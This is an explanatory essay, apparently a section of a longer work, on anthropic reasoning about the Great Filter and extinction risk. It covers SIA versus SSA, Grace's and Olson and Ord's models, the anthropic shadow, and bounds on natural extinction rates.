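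China may be the first to bring back Martian rocks. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch in 2028 and return in 2031, according to the Greek news report *Ανακάλυψη-μυστήριο στον Άρη* (ekriti.gr), though its samples may be very different from those Perseverance collected. Even if a laboratory found that microbes had made the leopard spots, it might be unable to tell whether the microbes were related to life on Earth.

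### A disputed gas on K2-18b

That problem would hardly arise for the planet K2-18b, because it orbits another star. It has about 8.6 times Earth's mass and 2.6 times its radius. A group led by the astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan thinks it may have an ocean under a hydrogen atmosphere. In 2023 the group reported a hint of dimethyl sulphide, a gas that on Earth comes mainly from living things. In 2025 it reported stronger evidence for this gas or a close relative, using a different instrument on the James Webb Space Telescope. The data favoured an atmosphere with one of these gases over one without them by about 20 to 1, but the comparison included only a few other molecules.

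Other astronomers have attributed the signal to noise, the instrument or a different molecule. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) finds that a gas-rich planet without dimethyl sulphide fits the observations. Even *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026), which defends the ocean hypothesis, describes a reanalysis that found no significant evidence of dimethyl sulphide. *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026), a review from August, calls the claims "thoroughly overturned", because further observations found no dimethyl sulphide and any ocean would probably be unstable.

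*A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of ten planets for more than 150 gases. The team found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two similar planets, but not on the other seven. They argue that an instrument error should have produced the hints whatever the target. This is a reasonable answer to one objection, but it does little to show that there is life there. On one of the other two planets, the best matches are isobutene and 1-pentene, both simple hydrocarbons, so the hints may reflect ordinary chemistry on this type of planet. Binet and colleagues say that astronomers need more observations to identify the molecules and determine whether they are linked to life.

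## What our own existence says about where the filter lies

Bostrom does not count our own existence as evidence in his argument about Mars. Other philosophers think it should count, and one of the rules they defend would make us nearly certain that the filter is ahead of us, even if we had only slightly suspected it before.

### One person or two

Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, he creates two people, in rooms 1 and 2. You know all this, and you wake up in a room whose number you can't see. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

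Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they imply. If a fair coin toss puts one person in your situation on heads and two on tails, the probability of tails is two-thirds.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers among whom you count yourself. If that class is everyone God created, all its members are in your situation however the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at one-half.

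Now you see that you are in room 1. You were certain to be there if the coin landed heads but had an even chance if it landed tails, so this favours heads by 2 to 1. The probability of heads returns to one-half under SIA and rises to two-thirds under SSA.

If a hypothesis $H$ implies $n$ observers in exactly your situation and $r$ observers in your reference class, the rules are

$$\text{SIA: } P(H \mid \text{you}) \propto P(H) \times n \qquad\qquad \text{SSA: } P(H \mid \text{you}) \propto P(H) \times \frac{n}{r}$$

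### Three planets

*Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) applied such rules to Hanson's argument. Its simplest example has three planets and three stages of life, with humanity at the middle stage. Each planet moves up through the stages until the filter stops it, and one planet always reaches the top. The filter has three possible positions, which start out equally likely. The table includes one observer for each planet at each stage.

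| Where the filter is | First stage | Our stage | Last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between our stage and the last | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Under SIA, the fact that you exist changes the even odds on the three worlds to 3:5:7. You then take into account that you are at the middle stage, as are a third of the observers in the first world, a fifth in the second and three-sevenths in the third. Multiplying the odds by these fractions gives 1:1:3, so there is a 60% chance that you are in the third world, where the filter is ahead.

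With a million planets instead of three, the odds would be 1:1:1,000,000. SIA favours a filter ahead of us because far more civilisations would then reach our stage than if the filter were behind us.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, by Xu, sets out the general case. The silence limits the product $p \times q$, where $p$ is the chance of reaching our stage and $q$ is the chance of expanding from it. SIA makes large values of $p$ more likely, because they mean more observers like us, and if $p$ is large then $q$ must be small. Suppose the product is one in ten billion and every order of magnitude of $p$ between one in ten billion and 1 starts out equally likely. SIA then makes each order of magnitude ten times as likely as the one below it. This gives a 90% chance that $p$ is above one in ten, in which case our chance of expanding is below one in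 a billion.

Grace points out that this reasoning can outweigh almost any initial optimism. Suppose you think there is a one in a billion chance that half the filter is ahead, and are otherwise sure that no more than one order of magnitude is. With Hanson's total of 22 orders, the pessimistic hypothesis implies about ten billion times as many civilisations at our stage as the optimistic one. Under SIA, your odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of the pessimistic hypothesis.

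### Why the danger can't be entirely benign

A small $q$ needn't mean extinction, since civilisations may be unable or unwilling to travel. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, asked whether all the probability under SIA could fall on such harmless explanations.

In their model, some civilisations expand in all directions at a speed $v$, and new civilisations can arise only in space that nobody has yet taken. The less often civilisations expand and the slower they travel, the more civilisations like ours can arise before the space fills up. If we are very unsure how often civilisations arise, SIA changes our earlier beliefs about $q$ and $v$ as follows, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

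$$P(q) \rightarrow \frac{P(q)}{q} \qquad\qquad P(v) \rightarrow \frac{P(v)}{v^3}$$

Someone who initially thought a $q$ of 1/2 and a $q$ of 1/1000 equally likely would become 99.8% confident that $q$ is 1/1000.

Olson and Ord then split $q$ into several independent challenges, such as surviving until the technology exists and choosing to use it. The same formula applies to each, so SIA makes us more pessimistic about every challenge that all civilisations must face, including survival.

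How much more pessimistic we should become depends on what we believed before. Suppose you were evenly divided between a 90% and a 50% chance of surviving. The formula raises the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 64%, which raises your overall estimate of the risk of extinction only from 30% to 36%. SIA leads to near certainty of extinction only for people who already gave some weight to extinction being almost inevitable. If you thought it far more plausible that intergalactic travel was impossible, SIA would mostly raise your confidence in that explanation instead.

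Searching the sky can't reverse SIA's effect on our beliefs about $q$. Even a perfect survey that found nobody would restore only our original beliefs about speed. Our original beliefs about $q$ would return only if we started to expand ourselves, which would be too late for the reassurance to be useful.

Olson and Ord suggest testing SIA through what it implies about ship speeds. Under SIA, someone who initially gives equal odds to top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light should become 99.9% confident in the slower one. If engineers found that much faster ships were practical, this would count against SIA or the model, and so against the pessimism about survival.

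*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) uses SIA to support a different explanation of the silence. It argues that under SIA we should expect a crowded universe, so something must be suppressing observers, and it proposes a destructive "infection". But an infection that stops civilisations before they reach our stage also reduces the number of observers like us, so SIA more strongly supports obstacles that stop civilisations only after that stage.

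### Life on Mars again

SIA also makes a discovery of life on Mars much less informative about where the filter lies. The earlier example began with a 50% probability of a filter at the origin of life, 30% of one later in our past and 20% of one ahead. Suppose a filter ahead would leave a million times as many civilisations at our stage as either of the others. Under SIA, the probability of a filter ahead is then 99.9996% before anyone looks at Mars. Finding independent microbes there would raise it to 99.9998%.

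An SIA supporter could therefore receive Bostrom's dreaded trilobite quite calmly. A sterile Mars would be equally uninformative, and no comfort.

### Reference classes and the Doomsday argument

Under SSA, the answer depends on who belongs in the reference class. The table applies both rules to Grace's example, first with three planets and then with a million. In both cases, one planet reaches the last stage.

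| Rule | Chance that the filter is ahead, 3 planets | Chance that the filter is ahead, 1 million planets |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 60% | over 99.999% |
| SSA, all three stages in the class | 45% | 60% |
| SSA, our stage and the last | 43% | 50% |
| SSA, the first stage and ours | 40% | 50% |
| SSA, our stage only | 33% | 33% |

If the reference class contains only observers at our own stage, all of them are in our position wherever the filter is, so our position is no evidence of where it lies. If the class also includes observers at later stages, a filter ahead of us would make them relatively rarer and our position more typical, which favours a filter ahead. If it includes observers at earlier stages, a filter between their stage and ours would make our position unusual, which counts against that filter and indirectly favours one ahead.

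The table also assumes that a planet at the last stage has no more observers than one at our stage. If that planet's civilisation filled a galaxy, its members would far outnumber all other observers in every world. SSA with all three stages in the reference class would then give nearly the same answer as SIA.

The Doomsday argument also depends on large future populations. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) explains that the argument relies on SSA and concludes that we have underestimated the risk of early extinction. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you are a random member of that total, you are a thousand times more likely to have your place in the order of births if the total is 200 billion. Someone who gave early extinction a 5% chance should therefore raise it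 to 98%.

SIA cancels this exactly. A total of 200 trillion gives you a thousand times as many chances to exist, which offsets the earlier factor of a thousand and returns your probability to 5%.

This doesn't help with the filter. The two totals differ only in how many people come after us, and under SIA, future people make no difference once we know our place in history. The possible positions of the filter also differ in how many civilisations reach our stage, and nothing cancels that difference.

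Grace's thesis compared SIA and SSA with full non-indexical conditioning, a rule that the statistician Radford Neal proposed. Under Neal's rule, the evidence is that somebody, somewhere, has exactly your memories. The more civilisations there are like ours, the more likely this is, so the rule usually gives similar results to SIA. Grace found that SIA and Neal's rule reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the result under SSA varies with the assumptions. Grace concluded that anyone confident that one of the three is correct should raise their estimate of that risk, and discussed what this means for particular causes of extinction, including AI.

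The rules differ much more in the size of the change than in its direction, with sizes ranging from nothing to near certainty. Brewer and colleagues later proposed a fourth rule, full indexical conditioning. It multiplies the probability that someone with your exact memories exists by the probability of picking that person at random from the reference class. In simple cases this gives the same fraction, $n/r$, as SSA, so it does not favor crowded universes as SIA does.

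Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. By that standard, the row with all three stages looks the most relevant, and it gives a 60% chance with a million planets. That would be a reason to worry, but it is well below the near certainty that SIA produces.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) is a story set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed their theories of the universe to two, which they consider equally plausible. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. As they prepare an experiment to find out which is right, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely.

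Bostrom doubts the philosopher's reasoning. SIA would also make us certain that the universe is infinite if we gave that any chance at all, although this is surely a question for astronomers. He thinks the mistake is to treat yourself as a random choice from all possible observers, including those who never exist, because you could only ever have found that you do exist. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* also finds several arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive.

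The objection applies to the filter because someone who infers from SIA that humanity will almost certainly fail settles a question about technology and politics the same way the philosopher settles one about physics.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, agrees that this is a bad result for SIA but thinks its supporters should consider accepting it, because SSA is just as presumptuous. Suppose a fair coin decides whether God creates one person in a red jacket, or that person and a million others in blue jackets. You see that your jacket is red. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, you should be confident, at a million to one, that only one person exists, while SIA leaves you at even odds.

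SSA's answer can also depend on whether missing people died or never existed, which seems irrelevant. In Carlsmith's version of an older example, God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. He then tosses a coin and kills the nine if it lands heads or the one if it lands tails. If you survive, both SSA and SIA give you a 10% chance of wearing red. Now suppose God tosses the coin first and creates only the people who would have survived. SIA still gives 10%, but SSA gives 50%.

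*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the Doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. In one example, a machine will pick a number from 1 to 50 and destroy the world if it picks 47. Otherwise, humanity will almost certainly have a very long future. If that future would multiply the total number of people by a thousand, someone who uses the Doomsday argument's reasoning should be about 95% confident that the machine will pick 47.

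Bostrom tries to avoid both kinds of presumption by letting the reference class change with what you know. In the red jacket example, people in the dark would belong to one class, and people who could see that their jackets were red would belong to another, so you could stay at 50% throughout. Carlsmith objects that this would stop us learning from ordinary evidence. Suppose there are a million people either way, all in red if the coin landed heads and only one in red if it landed tails. Seeing that your jacket is red should make you very confident of heads, but Bostrom's narrow class would leave you at 50%.

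These examples weaken the case for SSA more than they strengthen the case for SIA. Carlsmith himself hopes for a better rule than either, and notes that SIA breaks down once it has made us certain that the universe is infinite. If several hypotheses all imply infinitely many people like you, you can't choose between them by counting those people.

### Was intelligence hard to evolve?

The choice of rule also affects what we can learn from our own evolution. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss an argument that human engineers should be able to create intelligence because blind evolution managed it. The argument fails if evolution needed extraordinary luck, so they compare the hypothesis that most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> does.

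Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence multiplies the odds of easy over hard intelligence by 10<sup>1000</sup>. Even if other evidence favoured hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, an SIA supporter should be willing to risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting on easy intelligence.

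SIA favours easy evolution only up to a point. If intelligence usually evolved very quickly, few civilisations would find, as we do, that their planet had taken 4.5 billion years to produce them. If civilisations were also common and tended to expand, one of them would probably have colonised the Earth before we evolved. SIA therefore favours evolution that is fairly reliable but slow, followed by something that keeps civilisations from expanding.

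Readers who reject SIA can still learn from abilities that evolved outside our own line of descent. Our existence guaranteed that we would find intelligence in our own lineage, but not in octopuses. Our last common ancestor with them was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became impressively intelligent after their lines separated from ours.

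This makes it less likely that a large part of the past filter lies between simple worms and clever animals. It leaves room for one on either side. Nervous systems themselves may have taken enormous luck, and no other species has independently reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first. (A related selection effect, the anthropic shadow, concerns the disasters in our past.)

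### How crowded would the universe be?

In 2019, Finnveden used SIA to estimate how common expanding civilisations are. He started from very pessimistic beliefs about the origin of life, centred on one origin per 10<sup>100</sup> planets but spread over a huge range. He calculated that if civilisations travel at 80% of the speed of light, they could have reached us from about 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> Earth-like planets.

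Let $f$ be the chance that such a planet produces an intergalactic civilisation, and $M$ the number of planets within reach. SIA multiplies the probability of each value of $f$ by roughly $f$, while the absence of visitors multiplies it by $(1-f)^M$. Together, these two factors favour values of $f$ near $1/M$, where we would expect about one civilisation to have reached us. Finnveden's median for $f$ was 3.9 × 10<sup>-17</sup>, which corresponds to about 0.7 expected arrivals.

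On these estimates, other civilisations are already spreading through parts of the universe we cannot see. They would, on average, arrive first in 95% of the space our descendants could reach if they set out now.

This conclusion seems far more optimistic than Grace's because Finnveden deliberately left out the worst cases. He assumed that a civilisation like ours has at least a one in 10,000 chance of expanding, because he wanted to know how expansion would go if it were possible. If he had allowed much smaller chances, SIA would have favoured a large future filter too.

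He also argued that such a filter should make little difference to what we do, at least if we want to do the most good in total. If hardly any civilisations can expand, many more are making the same choices as we are, but each can affect much less of the future. These two effects roughly cancel, so our priorities should depend mainly on how likely we thought each possibility was before applying SIA.

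### The simulation reply

Grace's argument assumes that everyone who seems to be at our stage really is. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an advanced civilisation might run computer simulations of people like us. If the simulated people were conscious and couldn't tell they were simulated, they would count as observers in our situation.

Xu, whose essay draws on interviews with Shulman, argues that the possibility of simulations undercuts the conclusion that the filter is ahead. Suppose a civilisation that spread between galaxies would create a trillion times as many simulated people like us per galaxy as there would be real ones in a universe where every civilisation fails. SIA then favours expansion and simulation over universal failure by a trillion to one. Even if the chance that such simulations are possible were only one in a billion, the odds would still be a thousand to one in favour.

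A universe has the most simulated observers when civilisations expand often enough to use nearly all the available resources. Beyond that point, more civilisations add little, because they only divide up the same resources. If every civilisation failed, those resources would go unused, so SIA counts heavily against universal failure. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* also found that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations of us.

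A supporter of SIA might reply that simulated people can't be conscious, but they would have to be extraordinarily sure of it. If they accept that SIA turns a tiny chance of a future filter into near certainty, they can't consistently deny that it does the same for simulations.

The reply doesn't make our own future look much better. If we are in a simulation, the empty sky may be part of it, and so be little evidence about the universe outside. Carlsmith adds that our descendants would be less likely to have a vast future, because simulating one would take a lot of computing power. Xu doesn't endorse SIA and argues only about what it implies. Readers who find the simulation conclusion absurd have a reason to distrust SIA, and therefore to distrust the conclusion drawn from it that the filter is almost certainly ahead.

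## Why a record of survival can understate danger

People who study their own past may underestimate the risk from deadly events, because only a history with survivors leaves anyone to study it. This supposed bias is called the anthropic shadow. If it exists, the fact that our ancestors survived every asteroid, eruption and ice age they faced is weaker evidence than it seems that such disasters rarely kill everyone. This argument is separate from the Great Filter. It doesn't rely on our failure to find alien civilisations, so detecting one would not affect it.

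In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg compares the problem to one from the Second World War. The military counted the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised adding armour where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back.

### The model

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, begin with a single catastrophe that may or may not have happened in some stretch of the past. Let $P$ be the probability that it happened, and $Q$ the probability that humans survive it if it does. (Sandberg's lecture notes use $Q$ for the opposite, the probability that nobody survives.) Given that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe is in our past is

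$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{we exist}) = \frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

Their example is a volcanic eruption as large as the one at Toba, Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Then $P$ is 0.5, $Q$ is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

Suppose 1,000 planets have people on them, and a volcano erupts on 500, leaving survivors on only 50. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only those 50, or one in eleven, will have geologists who find traces of an eruption. If the geologists on all 550 planets pool their records, they will estimate the chance of an eruption at 9% when it is really 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

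The factor is $(1 - P + PQ)/Q$, so it grows as the catastrophe gets deadlier. With the same $P$, it is 1.5 if half the populations survive and about 50 if one in a hundred does. If none survive, it is infinite. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe us out.

Even disasters that leave some life alive can also be underrepresented in the record we see, because life seems to take tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction, and intelligent observers are unlikely to appear in the meantime. We should therefore expect to find fewer large disasters in the recent past than in the distant past, even if they have always been equally common. Ćirković and colleagues think the record of impact craters may show this pattern, since it contains few large, recent craters. The evidence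 is weak because huge impacts are rare in any period. One reader who replotted the craters in the comments on *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a blog post about the paper, saw only a faint sign of the pattern.

### Which hazards are affected?

According to Ćirković and colleagues, the bias affects hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are still quite uncertain, and whose frequency we estimate mainly from traces on Earth. They list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares.

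Evidence from beyond Earth can reduce the bias. Astronomers count exploding stars in other galaxies, which they would see whether or not one had ever sterilised a planet like ours. They can also use what they know about our part of the galaxy to estimate how often a star or black hole will pass close to the Sun. For asteroids, direct searches of the sky now matter more than old craters.

The Moon has been hit by the same population of asteroids as Earth, its craters hardly erode, and a large impact there would not have prevented us from existing. Sandberg's notes say that the Moon lacks the bias, but the 2010 paper says this is true only in theory, because nobody can yet date enough lunar craters precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about 3.9 billion years ago.

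Ćirković and colleagues also apply the argument to accelerator disasters. The most extreme is vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The usual reassurance is that the Earth and Moon have survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray collisions. But nobody could survive vacuum decay, so $Q$ is zero, and on this view the Earth's survival is no evidence that vacuum decay is rare.

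### The Earth's late birth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already tried to avoid this problem. They sought an upper limit on the rate of cosmic events that permanently sterilise a planet, without counting the Earth's survival as evidence.

Most such events would leave visible traces. No planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. Vacuum decay is the exception because it would spread at the speed of light, so we could never see it happen elsewhere before it reached us.

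For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space are destroyed at a constant rate, the chance that a region lasts until time $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the average wait. When $\tau$ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. Ours formed rather late. From estimates of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated how short $\tau$ could be before this became too much of a coincidence:

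| Confidence | Average wait is longer than |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years |

They also used an earlier safety report's estimate that nature would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. Combined with a limit of one event per billion years, this puts the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

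In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), Adrian Kent objects that a planet's formation date is usually not evidence about the rate of catastrophes. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If asteroids destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.5 billion years is the same whenever it formed. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works only for catastrophes that also prevent planets from forming later, as vacuum decay does. In the extended version of their paper, they thank Kent for finding loopholes in an earlier draft and use the formation date only for vacuum decay.

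Kent's criticism of the accelerator estimate is harder to answer. Under sufficiently cautious assumptions, the safety report shows only that natural events are ten times as frequent, rather than a thousand times. Kent also doubts that a one-in-a-trillion risk is reassuring when the loss would include every future generation.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Sterilising events are only part of the natural risk, since a much smaller event could wipe out humans and spare bacteria. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) tried to put an upper bound on the total natural risk, including risks that nobody has thought of.

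If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant $\mu$, the chance of lasting $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. A species would have about a one in a million chance of lasting that long at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, but would be almost certain to at very low rates. The table shows the rates at which surviving this long would be one tenth, or one millionth, as likely as at a rate close to zero.

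| Start of the record | Length in years | One in ten | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| An older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 is roughly 0.1% per century. These are upper limits, so the real risk could be far lower.

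The anthropic shadow might seem to undermine all of them. If science takes a very long time to develop, any species that can date its own fossils will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step to their model in which early humans become a species that can study its own past.

If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, because rare successes come quickly. In a world where species typically last a thousand years, the few that develop science must do it within about a thousand years, much as Hanson's hardest locks all open within the hour in the successful cases. Those species would see a much shorter record than ours.

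Humanity's record of survival is uninformative about extinction risk only if science needs nearly the whole 200,000 years to develop and can't arrive early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be one in hundreds of millions, and it would be odd to accept such an unlikely event while ruling out an earlier start to writing and science. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing of these developments was evidently not fixed.

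They also compared their limits with evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival:

- typical mammal species go extinct at a rate of, at most, about 1 in 560,000 a year
- *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years
- asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years
- the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million

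By one recent estimate, supervolcanic eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years. Humans would then have lived through about a dozen of them, which suggests that most are not very dangerous to the species. Ćirković and colleagues mention a theory that the Toba eruption reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, which would make our survival look lucky. But archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time.

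### Thomas's objection

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that the anthropic shadow exists but argue that it is small. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is nothing to correct for.

Thomas imagines a planet with one inhabitant per generation. Before each generation there is a chance $P$ of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known chance $Q$. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, counts the eruptions in the geological record and wants to estimate $P$. If $k$ eruptions happened in $n$ generations and none was fatal, the probability of that history is

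$$\binom{n}{k} P^k (1-P)^{n-k} \times Q^k$$

Since $P$ doesn't appear in the last factor, the deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect what Jack should infer about their frequency. He should estimate $P$ as $k/n$, just as he would estimate a coin's bias from the number of heads. Ćirković and colleagues wrote the same expression in different symbols when they extended their model to a series of disasters, but did not draw this conclusion.

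The factor of 5.5 is the correct answer to a different question, which is what Jack should expect to find if he already knows $P$. If he knew that $P$ was 1/2, he should expect to find eruptions before only one generation in eleven. It doesn't follow that he should conclude $P$ is 1/2 when he finds eruptions before one generation in eleven, because that would ignore how unlikely he was to exist at all if $P$ were 1/2.

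With two eruptions in 22 generations and a $Q$ of 0.1, life is about 79,000 times as likely to last all 22 generations if $P$ is 1/11 as it is if $P$ is 1/2. Given that life did last, two eruptions are about 15 times as likely if $P$ is 1/2. This second ratio is the shadow. It is a real effect, but the first ratio is much larger, so the overall odds are about 5,200 to 1 in favour of 1/11. Jack would get exactly the same odds from a coin that landed heads twice in 22 tosses.

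Thomas argues that Jack can treat his survival as evidence, even though he could never have observed the opposite. Thomas compares him with Jill, who lives on an imaginary Mars with no risk of extinction and studies the Earth from there. Jill could have found a dead planet, so she can surely count the Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about the Earth's history that Jill knows. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, and it's hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

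*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post by Toby Crisford, makes the point with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. Surviving is evidence that you picked the safer gun, so you have a reason not to swap guns for a second round. People who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1% for people who swap.

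If Thomas is right, the limits need no correction, and the Earth's long survival is good evidence against vacuum decay. The simple method would then give an average wait of at least 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, a stricter limit than Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' original figures would also stand.

### What if there are many planets?

Jill happened to live next door to the Earth. If she had instead searched a billion planets until she found one with people on it, she would have learned very little from its survival, because she would probably have found one anyway. Thomas gives a similar example about diet. Ten people who have reached 100 on a Mediterranean diet are excellent evidence that the diet is healthy if a researcher chose them when they were young, but no evidence if the researcher went looking for centenarians.

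The best reply to Thomas is that our situation may be more like the first case. In a universe with many planets like ours, somebody will be living on a lucky one however common disasters are. Whether this brings back the shadow depends on the rules for reasoning from our own existence. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper (Rose 2024), a commenter called Trammell worked through an example in which the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and no world lasts more than two years. You find yourself alive in the second year. Trammell calculated the answers for one planet, and Finnveden added a second planet. The table extends their results to very many planets, all with the same risk.

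| Rule | Chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 2 |
|---|---|
| SIA, any number of planets | 36% |
| SSA, one planet | 36% |
| SSA, two planets | 39% |
| SSA, very many planets | 41% |
| SSA, very many planets, only people in the second year in the reference class | 50% |

In the last row, you learn nothing from surviving, which is the anthropic shadow in its strongest form. Crisford had already found that this result requires both a large number of planets and a reference class limited to people at the same point in their planet's history. "The same point" is hard to define for aliens, and Ćirković and colleagues never argue for such a class. In the two rows above, surviving is still evidence of safety, only slightly weaker than it would be under SIA. Trammell attributes the difference to the Doomsday argument rather than to an anthropic shadow.

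The reply also works only if every planet faces the same risk. If half the planets were dangerous and half were safe, most people alive in the second year would be on safe ones. With very many planets, the answer would then be 36% under all of these rules. Volcanoes and comets presumably threaten some planets more than others, so the shadow should be weak for most of the hazards on the 2010 list. It could matter more for vacuum decay, which depends on laws of physics that all planets share.

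The dispute creates a problem for the argument about past steps. Bostrom holds that our existence is no evidence that intelligence arises easily, because in a large enough universe someone would exist either way. The same reasoning seems to imply that our survival is no evidence that universal hazards are rare. Conversely, anyone who agrees with Thomas that Jack's survival is evidence of a safe planet will find it hard to deny that our existence is some evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar question in the online discussion, asking why selection should explain why we find ourselves on a habitable planet but not why we find so few disasters in its past. Trammell replied that we can infer from a long record that our own planet is safe, but not that others are. This is true, but it doesn't settle what to believe about a risk that all planets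 share.

### Technologies without a record

Even if the shadow were strong, natural disasters would pose little danger in the next few centuries. In a 2022 defence of the shadow, Turchin and two anonymous co-authors imagine a hidden process that sterilises half of the surviving Earth-like planets every 100 million years. The Earth would have had about a one in 35 trillion chance of escaping for 4.5 billion years, but it would still have an even chance of escaping for another 100 million.

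They worry instead that we might set off a disaster that is long overdue. Their main example is the climate, which may be closer to a runaway greenhouse than its history suggests. This would connect the shadow to human technology, but only if the shadow is real and the danger builds up over time, since a disaster that strikes purely at random is never overdue.

None of these methods can estimate the danger of a new technology. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology from their limits. Particle accelerators are an exception, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise restrict their limits to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and name biotechnology and artificial general intelligence among the risks that future technology could bring. *Homo erectus*, for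 example, was exposed to volcanoes for 1.7 million years but never to the risks of laboratory research.

A short record of survival sets only a weak limit on risk. By the one in ten standard in the table above, surviving eighty years with nuclear weapons would rule out only yearly extinction risks above about 3%. For a technology ten years old, the figure is about 20%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the true risk from nuclear weapons may well have exceeded the natural one. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, those odds would make the risk in 1962 more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' loosest limit for a year of natural hazards.

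Sandberg estimates the yearly chance of nuclear war itself, starting from a prior under which every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. That prior has an average of 50% and a 90% range from 5% to 95%. After seventy years without a nuclear war, the average falls to 1.4%, with a 90% range from 0.07% to 4.1%.

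## Whether uncertainty alone explains the silence

Sandberg gives a wide range of probabilities for nuclear war, where most people would give a single figure. He takes the same approach with Drexler and Ord in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), the best-known attempt to explain the silence away. They argue that an empty sky is puzzling only to people who are too sure how common civilisations ought to be. If they are right, we don't need a future disaster to explain it.

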